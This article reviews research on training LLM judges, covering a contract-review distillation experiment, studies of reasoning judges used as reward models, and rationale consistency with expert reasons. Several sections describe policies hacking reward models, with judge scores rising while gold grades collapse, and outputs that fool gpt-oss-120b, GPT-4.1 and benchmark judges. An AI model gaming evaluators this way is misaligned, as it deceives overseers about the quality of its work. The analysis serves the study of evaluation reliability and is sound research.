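The filter removed the remaining 253 rows because no candidate matched. Of these, 153 concerned three statements: that confidential information covers only technical information, that the recipient must return or destroy some of it when the agreement ends, and that the recipient may copy some of it. This clustering suggests that the models consistently read these statements differently from the annotators. If a contract defines confidential information as "all material the company supplies", one reader may decide that the definition contradicts the first statement,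 and another that the contract does not address the statement. Koreeda and Manning wrote guidelines with examples for each statement, so their annotators could settle such questions consistently. A student can learn a convention like this from the labels, but the filter removes the rows that show it most clearly.

The second gate chose one rationale per row by checking each candidate's quotations against the contract. A quotation earned 3 points if it was exact, 2 if it matched after the software evened out spacing and punctuation, 1 if at least 60 per cent of its content words appeared in one continuous stretch, and 0 if the software could not find it. A candidate's score was the average of its quotations' points, divided by 3. A rationale with a single exact quotation scores 1, but adding a loosely copied passage worth 1 point lowers the score to 0.67, even if that passage is essential.

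Quotation scores determined the choice of rationale on only 21.8 per cent of rows, and Gemma's text won about three quarters of those. On 70.6 per cent the best candidates tied, and the rest had only one candidate. To break ties, the researchers preferred, in order, the student's first attempt, its later attempts, Gemma's first attempt and Gemma's later ones. As a result, the student wrote 80.2 per cent of its own training texts. Correct "not mentioned" rationales contain no quotations, so the second gate had nothing to compare on those 2,635 rows, which probably account for about half of the ties.

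The researchers later used the hidden evidence to assess the selection. Precision (P) is the share of quoted passages that people had also marked, and recall (R) is the share of marked passages that the rationales quoted. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). The oracle in the last row picks the candidate that best matches the human evidence, which a developer without evidence marks could not do.

| Choice among the survivors | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rows with a correct passage |
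|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survivor loaded | 0.915 | 0.534 | 0.675 | 83.0% |
| Best quotations, ties by loading order | 0.910 | 0.578 | 0.707 | 90.4% |
| Best quotations, ties favor the student | 0.890 | 0.569 | 0.694 | 90.0% |
| Oracle | 0.936 | 0.593 | 0.726 | 91.1% |

Nayakanti and colleagues used the third rule, whose improvement over the first survivor was 37 per cent of the oracle's. Favoring the student's own text lowered F1 by 0.013. Mahan and colleagues suspect that judges learn poorly from text unlike their own, which is a reason to accept the lower F1, but this experiment did not test whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

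Even the oracle's recall was below 0.6, so better selection could not have made the quotations complete. Where evidence existed, the selected rationales quoted 1.2 passages on average. Koreeda and Manning had their annotators mark redundant evidence too, and the test set has about two marked passages per row. A judge that quotes only one sufficient passage therefore loses recall even though it made no mistake.

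### How many matches could be luck

A three-way verdict is harder to guess than a two-way one, but 32 attempts more than make up for the added difficulty. Even a model that gives the recorded verdict only one time in twenty will match it at least once with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or 81 per cent. The student matched the recorded verdict on 78.8 per cent of the rows it had first missed.

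Later attempts supplied 17.9 per cent of the final training texts, so most of the set does not depend on repeated tries. But the texts from later attempts show signs of luck. On the 994 rows that both models first missed, the student matched the label within eight attempts 52.0 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for Gemma. Gemma was more accurate on the test set, so the student's higher rate may come more from unstable verdicts than from better reading.

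Zelikman and colleagues had warned about this kind of sampling, after finding that a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. Models trained on those examples did worse. They tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, whereas Nayakanti and colleagues used 1.0. They also warned that tasks where guessing often succeeds yield many poor rationales, and left open how to filter them out.

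The tie-breaking order probably made matters worse, because it ranks the student's later attempts above Gemma's first. The student's later attempts supplied 1,183 training texts, but only 741 of the covered rows lacked a correct first attempt from either model. So on at least 442 rows, the training text was a rationale that the student produced only after resampling, even though Gemma had matched the recorded verdict on its first attempt.

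The second gate catches invented quotations but not irrelevant or misleading ones. Suppose a contract forbids disclosure to anyone except employees, and the statement is that the recipient may share information with employees. A rationale could quote only the words that forbid disclosure and still conclude that the contract supports the statement. It would pass both gates because the verdict is right and the quotation is exact, even though the quoted words alone contradict the statement. Scoring against the human evidence would probably also count the quotation as correct, since it comes from the sentence that people marked.

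### The verdict comes before the stated reasons

The prompt tells the judge to reason step by step and then return a structured block. Within the block, the verdict comes first, followed by a short explanation, a confidence score and the quotations. A language model writes from left to right, so neither the explanation nor the quotations can influence the verdict. Only the free text before the block can. Let f be the free text, v the verdict, and e everything written after the verdict. Then

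$$p(f, v, e \mid x) = p(f \mid x)\; p(v \mid x, f)\; p(e \mid x, f, v).$$

In the last factor, the evidence depends on the verdict. If the free text works through the relevant clauses, the later explanation may repeat reasoning that influenced the verdict. But both gates and the evidence scores ignore the free text, so the experiment assesses quotations that the judge chose after giving its verdict.

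The label-only judge learned to open the block immediately, without any free text. In the evaluation, it received the longer prompt, which it had not been trained on. If it still opened the block immediately, it chose a verdict before writing its reasons. Its accuracy was almost the same with the longer prompt (0.896) as with the short prompt from its training (0.899), which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

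*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a comparison of ways to train safety classifiers, describes the best placement of a rationale in training as unsettled. Koreeda and Manning's results are a reason to try putting the evidence first. Their models classified statements as supported or contradicted, using either the whole contract or only the passages that people had marked. With the marked passages, accuracy rose from 0.883 to 0.918 for a small model and from 0.899 to 0.908 for a larger one. Passages chosen by the judge would help less than passages chosen by people, and they can help only if the judge quotes them before deciding.

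### Label-only training gives more accurate verdicts

The table compares the student before training with the two trained copies. All three used the longer prompt. The last three rows cover only the 1,188 test rows with human-marked evidence.

| Measure | Untrained | Filtered rationales | Bare verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all rows | 0.747 | 0.797 | 0.896 |
| Accuracy where the statement is supported | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.911 |
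| Accuracy where it is contradicted | 0.764 | 0.736 | 0.832 |
| Accuracy where it is not mentioned | 0.590 | 0.715 | 0.895 |
| Evidence F1 | 0.493 | 0.556 | 0.564 |
| Rows with all quotations verbatim | 59.7% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Rows with any quotation | 96.5% | 92.5% | 93.4% |

A program that ignores the contract and always gives the usual verdict for each statement scores 0.659, so the untrained student's 0.747 is a modest starting point. The student's main weakness was marking statements as supported or contradicted when the contract didn't mention them. Training on filtered rationales produced 104 more correct verdicts than the untrained student, with a gain of 113 on "not mentioned" rows and a loss of 9 on the rest. Label-only training produced 311 more than the untrained student, with gains of 275 on "not mentioned" rows and 36 on the rest.

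Part of the rationale-trained judge's gain may come from learning how often each verdict is right. To estimate this, Nayakanti and colleagues changed the untrained student's verdicts according to the errors it had made on each statement in the training set, without consulting the contracts again. This reproduced 37 per cent of the gain.

The label-only judge's 9.9-point lead may not be due only to the absence of rationales. That judge also trained on slightly more rows, including the hard ones that the filter dropped. On the three statements where most of those rows cluster, it led by 0.870 to 0.661. But it also led on the other 14 statements, by 0.901 to 0.826, so the missing rows are unlikely to explain most of the difference. The rationale-trained judge also produced 39 outputs without a readable verdict, which counted as wrong, while the label-only judge produced none. Excluding those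 39 cases reduces the lead to 8.5 points.

The weight on the verdict during training is harder to rule out as an explanation. The rationales had a median length of 312 tokens, while a 71-character label-only target has perhaps 20. If the software averaged the loss over tokens, as is common, the verdict counted more than ten times as heavily in label-only training as in training with rationales. Nayakanti and colleagues also trained a version on the rationales for a second pass, and its accuracy was 0.796, but a second pass doesn't change the verdict's share of each target. Averaging the verdict's loss separately would show whether the rationales themselves did harm or only reduced the weight on the verdict.

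On other tasks, filtered rationales have sometimes beaten bare answers. Zelikman and colleagues' model solved 10.7 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems after training on filtered rationales, and 5.8 per cent after training on answers alone. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 18 tasks with Llama 2 7B. For each item, GPT-3.5 wrote rationales until one reached the correct answer, up to a limit of ten. Training on these rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematics problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks.

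Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the harm came from the length of the rationales or from their content. When they replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy returned to about the label-only level. They then examined 100 items that only the rationale-trained models got wrong. In 75 the reasoning was illogical or off the point, in 23 it just restated the question, and in only 2 did the answer conflict with the reasoning. Most of the errors therefore appeared in the rationale before the answer.

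In their experiments, rationales tended to help most where label-only training did poorly. Contract review does not look like such a task, since label-only training reached an accuracy of 0.896. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) also found that small models often classify text as well without reasoning as with it, although it tested prompting rather than training. Reasoning helped more with subjective judgments than with objective ones in that benchmark, which complicates a simple division of tasks.

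### Two routes to better evidence

Both kinds of training improved the quotations by similar amounts. Evidence F1 rose by 0.062 with filtered rationales and by 0.071 with bare verdicts, although the bare-verdict training included no quotations. The difference of 0.009 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.028, so it could easily be due to chance.

The share of rows with only verbatim quotations also rose. Most of the inexact quotations were contract passages with altered or missing words, which still matters to a lawyer who searches for the quoted sentence. The software located all but three or four of each judge's quotations in the contract.

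Nayakanti and colleagues propose that the two judges improved for different reasons. A judge that wrongly answers "not mentioned" quotes nothing, so it misses all the evidence on that row. On their account, the label-only judge found more evidence because it gave more correct verdicts. The rationale-trained judge gave 9 fewer correct verdicts on the rows with evidence and quoted something on fewer of them, yet the number of human-marked passages it found rose from 844 to 987. Its improvement must therefore have come from better quotations.

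The numbers support this explanation for the rationale-trained judge but not for the label-only one. On the rows with evidence, the label-only judge gave only 36 more correct verdicts than the untrained student but found 154 more marked passages. At about two marked passages per row, 36 rows would account for only about 70 of these, even if the judge found every passage. It also quoted something on fewer rows than the untrained student (93.4 per cent against 96.5). Among rows with quotations, the share where every quotation was verbatim was 78.0 per cent for the label-only judge, compared with 61.8 for the untrained student and 75.8 for the rationale-trained judge.

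A comparison on the 1,037 rows where all three judges gave at least one quotation that the software could find supports the same conclusion. Differences in which judges wrongly answered "not mentioned" hardly matter on these rows, yet F1 was still 0.510 for the untrained student, 0.586 after training on rationales and 0.590 after training on bare verdicts. The subset is not random, since it leaves out rows where training made a judge stop quoting, but the label-only judge's advantage over the untrained student was no smaller than on the full set. More correct verdicts may have contributed, but most of the label-only improvement also seems to come from better quotations.

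It is not clear why training on bare verdicts would improve quotations. The label-only judge may have skipped the free text and started with the block, and perhaps it copies more accurately with less text in between. A developer could test this by giving the untrained student a prompt that forbids free text.

The student may also have seen the answers before. ContractNLI, including its evidence marks, has been public since 2021, and fine-tuning may have made memorised material easier for the model to retrieve. Nayakanti and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which also applies to the label-only judge's accuracy. That accuracy is close to the 0.892 of the best system in Koreeda and Manning's paper, which was trained on the evidence marks as well as the labels, but the two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison is only rough. A test on unpublished contracts would address the concern.

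The measures of evidence are also less independent of the training than they look. Nayakanti and colleagues used the same matching rule to select the training rationales and to score the final quotations, which could favor the rationale-trained judge. They treat the verbatim rate as free from this problem, but the second gate gave its highest mark to exact quotations, so it selected for them directly. The label-only judge was trained without that gate, so the shared rule cannot explain its gains.

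Each method had only one training run, on one dataset and with one student. The confidence interval for the accuracy lead, from 8.3 to 11.5 points, covers variation among test rows but not among training runs. Before training, the researchers had set three targets for an earlier version of the project: accuracy of 0.850, evidence F1 of 0.600, and verbatim quotations on 70 per cent of rows. The rationale-trained judge met only the quotation target, by a tenth of a point. The label-only judge met the accuracy and quotation targets but missed the evidence target.

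### The most accurate judge may not cite the best evidence

Nayakanti and colleagues also tested Gemma and two commercial models without training them. The table lists all six systems by accuracy.

| System | Accuracy | Evidence F1 | All quotations verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, bare verdicts | 0.896 | 0.564 | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.808 | 0.493 | 48.7% |
| Student, filtered rationales | 0.797 | 0.556 | 70.1% |
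| Gemma-4-31B | 0.786 | 0.625 | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.771 | 0.594 | 70.9% |
| Student, untrained | 0.747 | 0.493 | 59.7% |

GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the four untrained systems, but its evidence F1 was no better than the untrained student's and it had the lowest verbatim rate. Gemma and Claude had the two highest evidence scores. A company that must show a reviewer the relevant clause would therefore choose badly if it compared only verdict accuracy.

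The correlation between accuracy and evidence F1 across the six systems was 0.12, but six points are too few for a stable estimate. The correlation between accuracy and the verbatim rate was −0.27 for the four untrained systems and 0.20 with the two trained systems included. The reversals in the table are better evidence than these correlations.

With some prompts, a judge can be accurate without giving any evidence. The label-only judge was most accurate (0.899) with the short prompt, which did not ask for quotations, and the judge gave none.

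## Distilled reasoning judges as trainers of other models: the gpt-oss-120b experiment

The contract judges had no effect on the wording of the documents they reviewed. But when a developer uses a judge's verdicts as rewards, the model being trained (the policy) writes more of whatever scores well, so the verdicts change the responses the judge sees next. If the judge mistakenly gives a high score to one response in a thousand, the policy can learn to write that kind of response most of the time. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested whether rationales help a judge used for training. They trained small judges with and without rationales, used each one to train other models, and had a much larger judge grade the results.

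### One model as labeller, teacher and examiner

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human graders with a fixed "gold" model, because people cannot grade every stage of a training run. The gold model labels data for a smaller judge, the smaller judge rewards the policy, and the gold model grades the policy. In the experiments, the smaller judge's rewards kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell, which is how reward hacking shows up in this design.

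Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting as the gold standard. They wanted a model whose thinking text a student could copy, and they avoided Qwen models because the students were Qwen models themselves. gpt-oss-120b scored each response from 0 to 9, mainly on how precisely the response followed the user's instruction. About 164,000 scored responses came from the public preference data behind Tulu 3, an open chat model.

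The non-reasoning judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and they learned to predict the score alone. The reasoning judges, which stopped at 8 billion because of their cost, first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's thinking and score. They then went through reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and raises the probability of those that earn more than the group's average. If the gold score was s and the judge predicted ŝ, the reward was

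$$r(s,\hat{s}) = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}.$$

A score that was off by one received a reward of 0.99, and one that was off by three received 0.89. The reward did not depend on the rationale, so this reinforcement learning stage was outcome-only training. Its main benefit was to reduce the share of the judges' outputs that repeated themselves or never ended, from 5–10 per cent after distillation alone to less than 1 per cent.

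Rejection sampling would have rejected nothing here, because the label was the score at the end of gpt-oss-120b's own rationale. The verdict matched the label every time, so the filtered distribution q was the same as the teacher's distribution p. No rationale could pass by luck, but nothing checked the teacher's scores either. If gpt-oss-120b overrates some kind of response, the training set contains the inflated scores and arguments for them.

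### Close scores on a fixed test

Liu and colleagues measured agreement between each judge and gpt-oss-120b on 738 responses with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where D<sub>o</sub> is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same response, and D<sub>e</sub> is the difference one would expect if the scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The figures below are alpha times 100.

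The distilled 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.34, and a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.82. Before fine-tuning, the same 14-billion-parameter model scored only 41.73 without reasoning, so learning gpt-oss-120b's scores made far more difference than writing a rationale. A developer choosing by this test would prefer the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge to the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which scored 85.94 and has to write hundreds of tokens per response.

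The team also trained judges to pick the better of two responses. At 8 billion parameters, the reasoning judge matched gpt-oss-120b's choice 94.8 per cent of the time and the non-reasoning judge 90.0 per cent. The gap is under five percentage points, but the reasoning judge disagreed with gpt-oss-120b about half as often. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 85.0 and 79.8 per cent, a gap of about the same size.

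### What the judges did as trainers

Each judge then trained three policies, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. The policies trained on about 117,000 instructions that the judges had not seen, generating eight responses to each. The reward was the judge's mean score rather than its most likely score. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps and took about 120 hours. Hosting a reasoning judge took 32 GPUs, as many as training the policy.

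Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b grades peaked higher and collapsed later, but they collapsed even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. The researchers also tried penalizing the Llama policy trained with that judge for moving away from its starting point, but none of the four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, helped.

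With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the policies' grades from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the grades peaked and then declined, though they peaked higher and declined less than with its non-reasoning counterpart. An untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring was little use as a trainer. It soon gave its policies higher rewards, but their grades from gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement.

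The judges that compared pairs of responses showed the same contrast in a smaller test, which used one judge size and the Llama policy. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and training took about six times as long.

### Rare mistakes and a policy that finds them

A judge's agreement on a fixed test depends mostly on ordinary responses. Suppose one response in a thousand has a feature that makes the judge give it a 9 when it deserves a 2, and the judge scores everything else perfectly. A random test of 738 responses has a 48 per cent chance of containing no such response. If it contains one, and scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, the agreement figure falls by about half a point.

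Policy training gives the mistake many more chances to appear. Each step in this experiment used at least 1,024 responses, so 1,200 steps produced more than a million responses. Around 1,200 of those would have the feature even if the policy learned nothing from the first few.

But the policy does learn from them. Suppose a developer trains it to maximize a reward R, with a penalty of strength τ for moving away from the starting policy p<sub>0</sub>. The best policy under this objective is

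$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\tau}.$$

If ordinary responses score 6, the odds of an overrated response that scores 9 rise by a factor of e<sup>3/τ</sup>. Such responses go from 0.1 per cent of the policy's output to 2 per cent with τ = 1, and to 96 per cent with τ = 0.3. A strong penalty limits this rise, but it also limits real improvement, because a response that deserves a 7 then gains very little probability. This trade-off may be why the four penalties failed, although their strengths do not correspond directly to τ because GRPO rescales rewards.

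GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so eight responses that score between 8.90 and 8.95 can change the policy as much as eight that score between 3 and 8. Once most responses score close to 9, small quirks in the judge's scoring determine what the policy learns next.

A fixed test is more informative when nobody trains on the judge's verdicts. In best-of-N sampling, an unchanging model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one the judge rates highest. A set of 16 responses includes one of the overrated kind only 1.6 per cent of the time. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name, found that benchmark scores strongly predict how well a reward model does at best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, an important factor was whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model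 family.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) even found a negative correlation between reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the improvement of the policies they trained. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted that improvement better. Liu and colleagues drew their test and training instructions from the same collection, so unfamiliar prompts cannot explain their result, but the policies' responses had changed.

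### The teacher's reasoning matters more than having some

A reasoning judge might be a better trainer because it reasons before scoring or because of the kind of reasoning it learned to write. The researchers tested these explanations by training 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges with reinforcement learning alone. These judges still reasoned before every score, but they had never seen gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, agreement fell only from 85.94 to 85.10. Yet the policies trained by these judges hacked the reward much as policies trained by non-reasoning judges did.

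Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had also found in *RM-R1* that reinforcement learning alone did not fully bring out a judge's reasoning. They first trained the judge on about 8,700 rationales that stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, had written to justify known labels, and then rewarded it for correct verdicts. Their 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 81.2 per cent on three benchmarks, compared with 77.7 for GPT-4o. The benchmarks were fixed tests, so they could not reveal the failure that Liu and colleagues saw in policy training.

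Giving a non-reasoning judge some of the teacher's guidance did not work either. In another ablation, gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the 14-billion-parameter judge read it before scoring. Agreement rose from 87.82 to 89.72, the highest figure reported for any scoring judge, but the policies still hacked the reward. The rubrics may have failed because gpt-oss-120b wrote them from the instruction alone, so they could cover what a good answer needs but not unexpected faults in a particular response.

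The length of the rationales mattered too. The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each set of rationales. The trained judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average, and their agreement was 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34. Most of the gain in agreement came between low and medium effort. Policies trained by the medium-effort judge got better grades than those trained by the low-effort judge, but on average lower grades than those trained by the high-effort judge.

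This comparison does not isolate the effect of length. For the two shorter settings, the researchers kept only items on which gpt-oss-120b gave the same verdict as it had at high effort. This label-match filter removed some items, so the low-effort judge trained on about 125,000 instead of 164,000. The high-effort judge also had an advantage because it learned to copy the exact procedure that would later grade the policies it trained.

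Huang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B did better on RewardBench when trained on R1's short explanations than on its full text. The Qwen3 students could already reason at length before training, which may be why they did better with long rationales.

The table lists the scoring judges for which there are both agreement figures and policy results.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' grades from gpt-oss-120b |
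|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.82 | Collapsed |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.72 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Collapsed |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.88 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 85.99 | Better than low effort, below high |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.94 | High |
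| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.34 | High |

Three judges have an agreement of about 86, and the policies they trained received low, middling and high grades. The paper gives exactly 85.99 for two of the judges, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Even without those two rows, agreement is a poor way to rank the judges, since the policies trained by the judge with the highest agreement collapsed, while those trained by the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge, whose agreement was almost four points lower, did not.

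### High scores for bad answers

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the best-scoring policies had succeeded with outputs that misled gpt-oss-120b and other LLM judges. A high gold-standard score therefore did not mean a good answer. The reasoning judges had not prevented reward hacking, and the gold-standard scores no longer revealed it because the policies had hacked the gold-standard judge as well as the judges that trained them.

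The policies also received inflated scores on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline. The Llama policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2, but only 39.1 per cent on the harder general prompts. The policy trained by the judge that compared pairs of responses scored 90.8 and 86.2 per cent, within two points of o3 on both. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model is not as capable as o3, so these results show a weakness in the benchmark's judge.

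One interpretation is that a distilled judge shares its teacher's blind spots. Let Q be the true quality of a response, b the teacher's error and d the student's departure from the teacher. Then the gold score G and the student's reward J are

$$G = Q + b, \qquad J = Q + b + d.$$

Training rewards the policy for raising J, which it can do through any of the three terms. Suppose it produces a response with a true quality of 1 that the student scores 9. If the error belongs only to the student (d = 8), the gold score is 1 and the hacking is obvious. If the student learned the error from its teacher (b = 8), the gold score is also 9 and the hacking looks like progress. Learning the teacher's reasoning may keep d small even on strange responses, which would leave b as the easiest term to exploit.

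Liu and colleagues did not measure these terms, so the explanation remains an interpretation. The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone are consistent with it, since they were not trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and their policies' gains did not carry over to gpt-oss-120b. But the same kind of response also misled GPT-4.1, which was not the teacher, so the weakness may be common among language models. In that case, distillation may only have made the judges harder to fool, so that the policies kept changing during training until they produced a kind of response that works on almost any judge.

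Distilling students from two unrelated teachers would help decide between these explanations. Each teacher would grade the policies trained by both students. If students inherit their teachers' blind spots, each teacher should overrate the policies its own student trained.

Other writers have raised the general concern. According to *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), distillation can make models agree because they inherited the same way of deciding, rather than because each reasoned independently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that a judge distilled from a single teacher inherits its biases, such as favoring longer responses or responses in a particular position. It recommends checking every distilled judge against independent human ratings, for which the teacher's grades are no substitute.

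### When the gold standard does not reason

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that non-reasoning judges usually trained the better policies for creative writing. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gives only a verdict. They had trained it to choose the story with more Reddit votes, and it did so on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts as labels to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, either on the verdicts alone or by reinforcement learning with reasoning.

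At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard more often than the non-reasoning judge did. But the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak Elo rating in seven of eight matched settings. Its average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. Five of the eight confidence intervals excluded zero, but the intervals do not account for variation between repeated training runs.

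These results conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than they seem to. The reasoning judges here were trained by reinforcement learning alone, which also failed when gpt-oss-120b was the gold standard. The failures were similar too. With a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. An earlier version of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which was 79.2 per cent accurate, was also a better trainer than a later version that was 82.3 per cent accurate.

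The two experiments differ more sharply on distillation. Raychev and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter judge that was 60.0 per cent accurate. STaR raised its accuracy only to 60.7 per cent, copying the thinking of Qwen3-32B raised it to 64.7, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2. Their gold standard includes no rationales, so the copied thinking had to come from a separate model with its own preferences among stories. In the Meta and Yale experiment, the same model assigned the scores and wrote the rationales, so its reasoning was a direct guide to the scores.

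In both experiments, the most successful judges had learned to decide the way their gold standard did. They were trained to copy its reasoning in the experiment where it reasoned, and on bare verdicts in the one where it gave only verdicts. This fits the idea of shared blind spots, though two experiments cannot establish it. Raychev and colleagues suggest that some of the non-reasoning judges' advantage could come from preferences they share with the gold standard. When a larger Qwen3 model compared the two kinds of policy, it preferred the non-reasoning judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the non-reasoning judge's policy opened with the same line when the policy's gold rating was at its highest.

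A panel of judges from different companies is less likely to share one model's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used such a panel to test gpt-oss-120b itself as a trainer. gpt-oss-120b rewarded a 7-billion-parameter policy for meeting the criteria in medical and scientific rubrics, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked its decisions. On the untrained policy's responses, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria. During training, all three panel members rejected 15 to 28 per cent of the criteria that it newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the trainer, the rejected share in medicine rose from 39 to 65 per cent, so a stronger judge reduced the hacking.

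The panel's results were inconclusive about whether the answers had improved. Mahmoud and colleagues also had strong judges grade the responses without the rubric. Judges with the rubric preferred the policy that gpt-oss-120b had trained, while judges without it preferred the original model. This was because the trained policy's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

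## Right verdicts for the wrong reasons: comparing judges' reasons with experts' reasons

A judge trained only on whether its verdicts are right gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a careful check. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, studied how this affects the reasons the judge writes. They compared a judge's reasons, before and after training, with the explanations that expert annotators wrote for HelpSteer3's response pairs. GRAM-R², by a different group, also drew on these explanations.

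### Counting shared reasons

GPT-5 first split the experts' free-text explanations into single reasons. It was instructed to keep specific problems that could be confirmed in the responses, merge duplicates, and drop vague or neutral remarks. These rules remove most praise, as well as comments such as one response being "less subjective". The resulting test set has 1,000 response pairs, 250 each from general conversation, code, science and technology, and multilingual tasks. Each pair has three to seven expert reasons, 4.37 on average. The researchers read 93 of the lists and found them true to the original explanations.

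The judge under test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. In a procedure called MetaJudge, a second language model compares these reasons with the expert's, giving each pair of expert reason h and judge's reason j a score s<sub>hj</sub> between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if the judge's reason names the same fault with its key details, and 0 if it misses the fault, contradicts the expert or is too vague to locate the problem. Each reason can take part in only one match. Otherwise a single broad reason such as "Response A ignores the instructions" could match three separate expert reasons about length, format and a missing name.

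Rationale consistency is the mean share of expert reasons that the judge recovers,

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|H_i|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(h,j)\in\pi} s_{hj},$$

where H<sub>i</sub> is the expert list for pair i and π is any one-to-one matching between the lists. A judge that finds every expert reason scores 1, although five reasons can cover at most 71 per cent of a list of seven.

In one test pair, a user wanted advertisements for "Tips", with the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, and a "count limit 100". Response A offered four slogans with hashtags. Response B offered three labelled options, described in the heading as under 100 characters. The experts preferred B because A leaves out the name "Tips", uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, though they also noted that B drops the idea of playing in advance.

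Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, both chose B. o3-mini's reasons included that B mentions the character limit, uses emoji and labels its options clearly. It accepted the claim in B's heading without checking it, and gave none of the experts' four reasons. The larger model, o3, correctly wrote that A breaks the limit and never names the product, and listed B's omission of the advance play as a weakness. It gave three of the four reasons, missing only the hashtags.

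The example also shows how much the expert list depends on interpretation. A's first slogan has 119 characters with its hashtags and 95 without them, and the user never said whether the limit of 100 meant characters or words. Wang and colleagues call it a word count in one passage and a character count in another. A judge that reasonably assumed the limit was in words would have lost credit.

Across 19 models, consistency with experts' reasons generally rose with accuracy, but some models with similar accuracy differed widely in consistency. o3-mini's consistency was almost 50 per cent lower than o3's. Even the best models reached only about 0.4, a score that is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would also give.

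### Rewarding the reasons along with the verdict

Wang and colleagues then trained judges from two Qwen3 models, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. They used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the Meta and Yale experiment, and gave each model two kinds of reward. The outcome-only reward was the usual 1 or 0 for the verdict, and the combined reward multiplied this by a score for the reasons,

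$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P(k)\, m_k,$$

where m<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge's kth reason matches an expert reason and 0 if it does not, and P(k) is the share of its first k reasons that match.

Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match three of them. The score is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4, or 0.60. If the same matches come third, fourth and fifth, the score is 0.36, so a judge scores higher by putting the important faults first. Unmatched reasons after the last match do not lower the score, and training did not limit the length of the list, so a judge could safely add guesses at the end. The test's limit of five reasons prevents this from inflating the results.

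A wrong verdict earns nothing under the combined reward, however good the reasons are. A right verdict with no matching reason also earns nothing.

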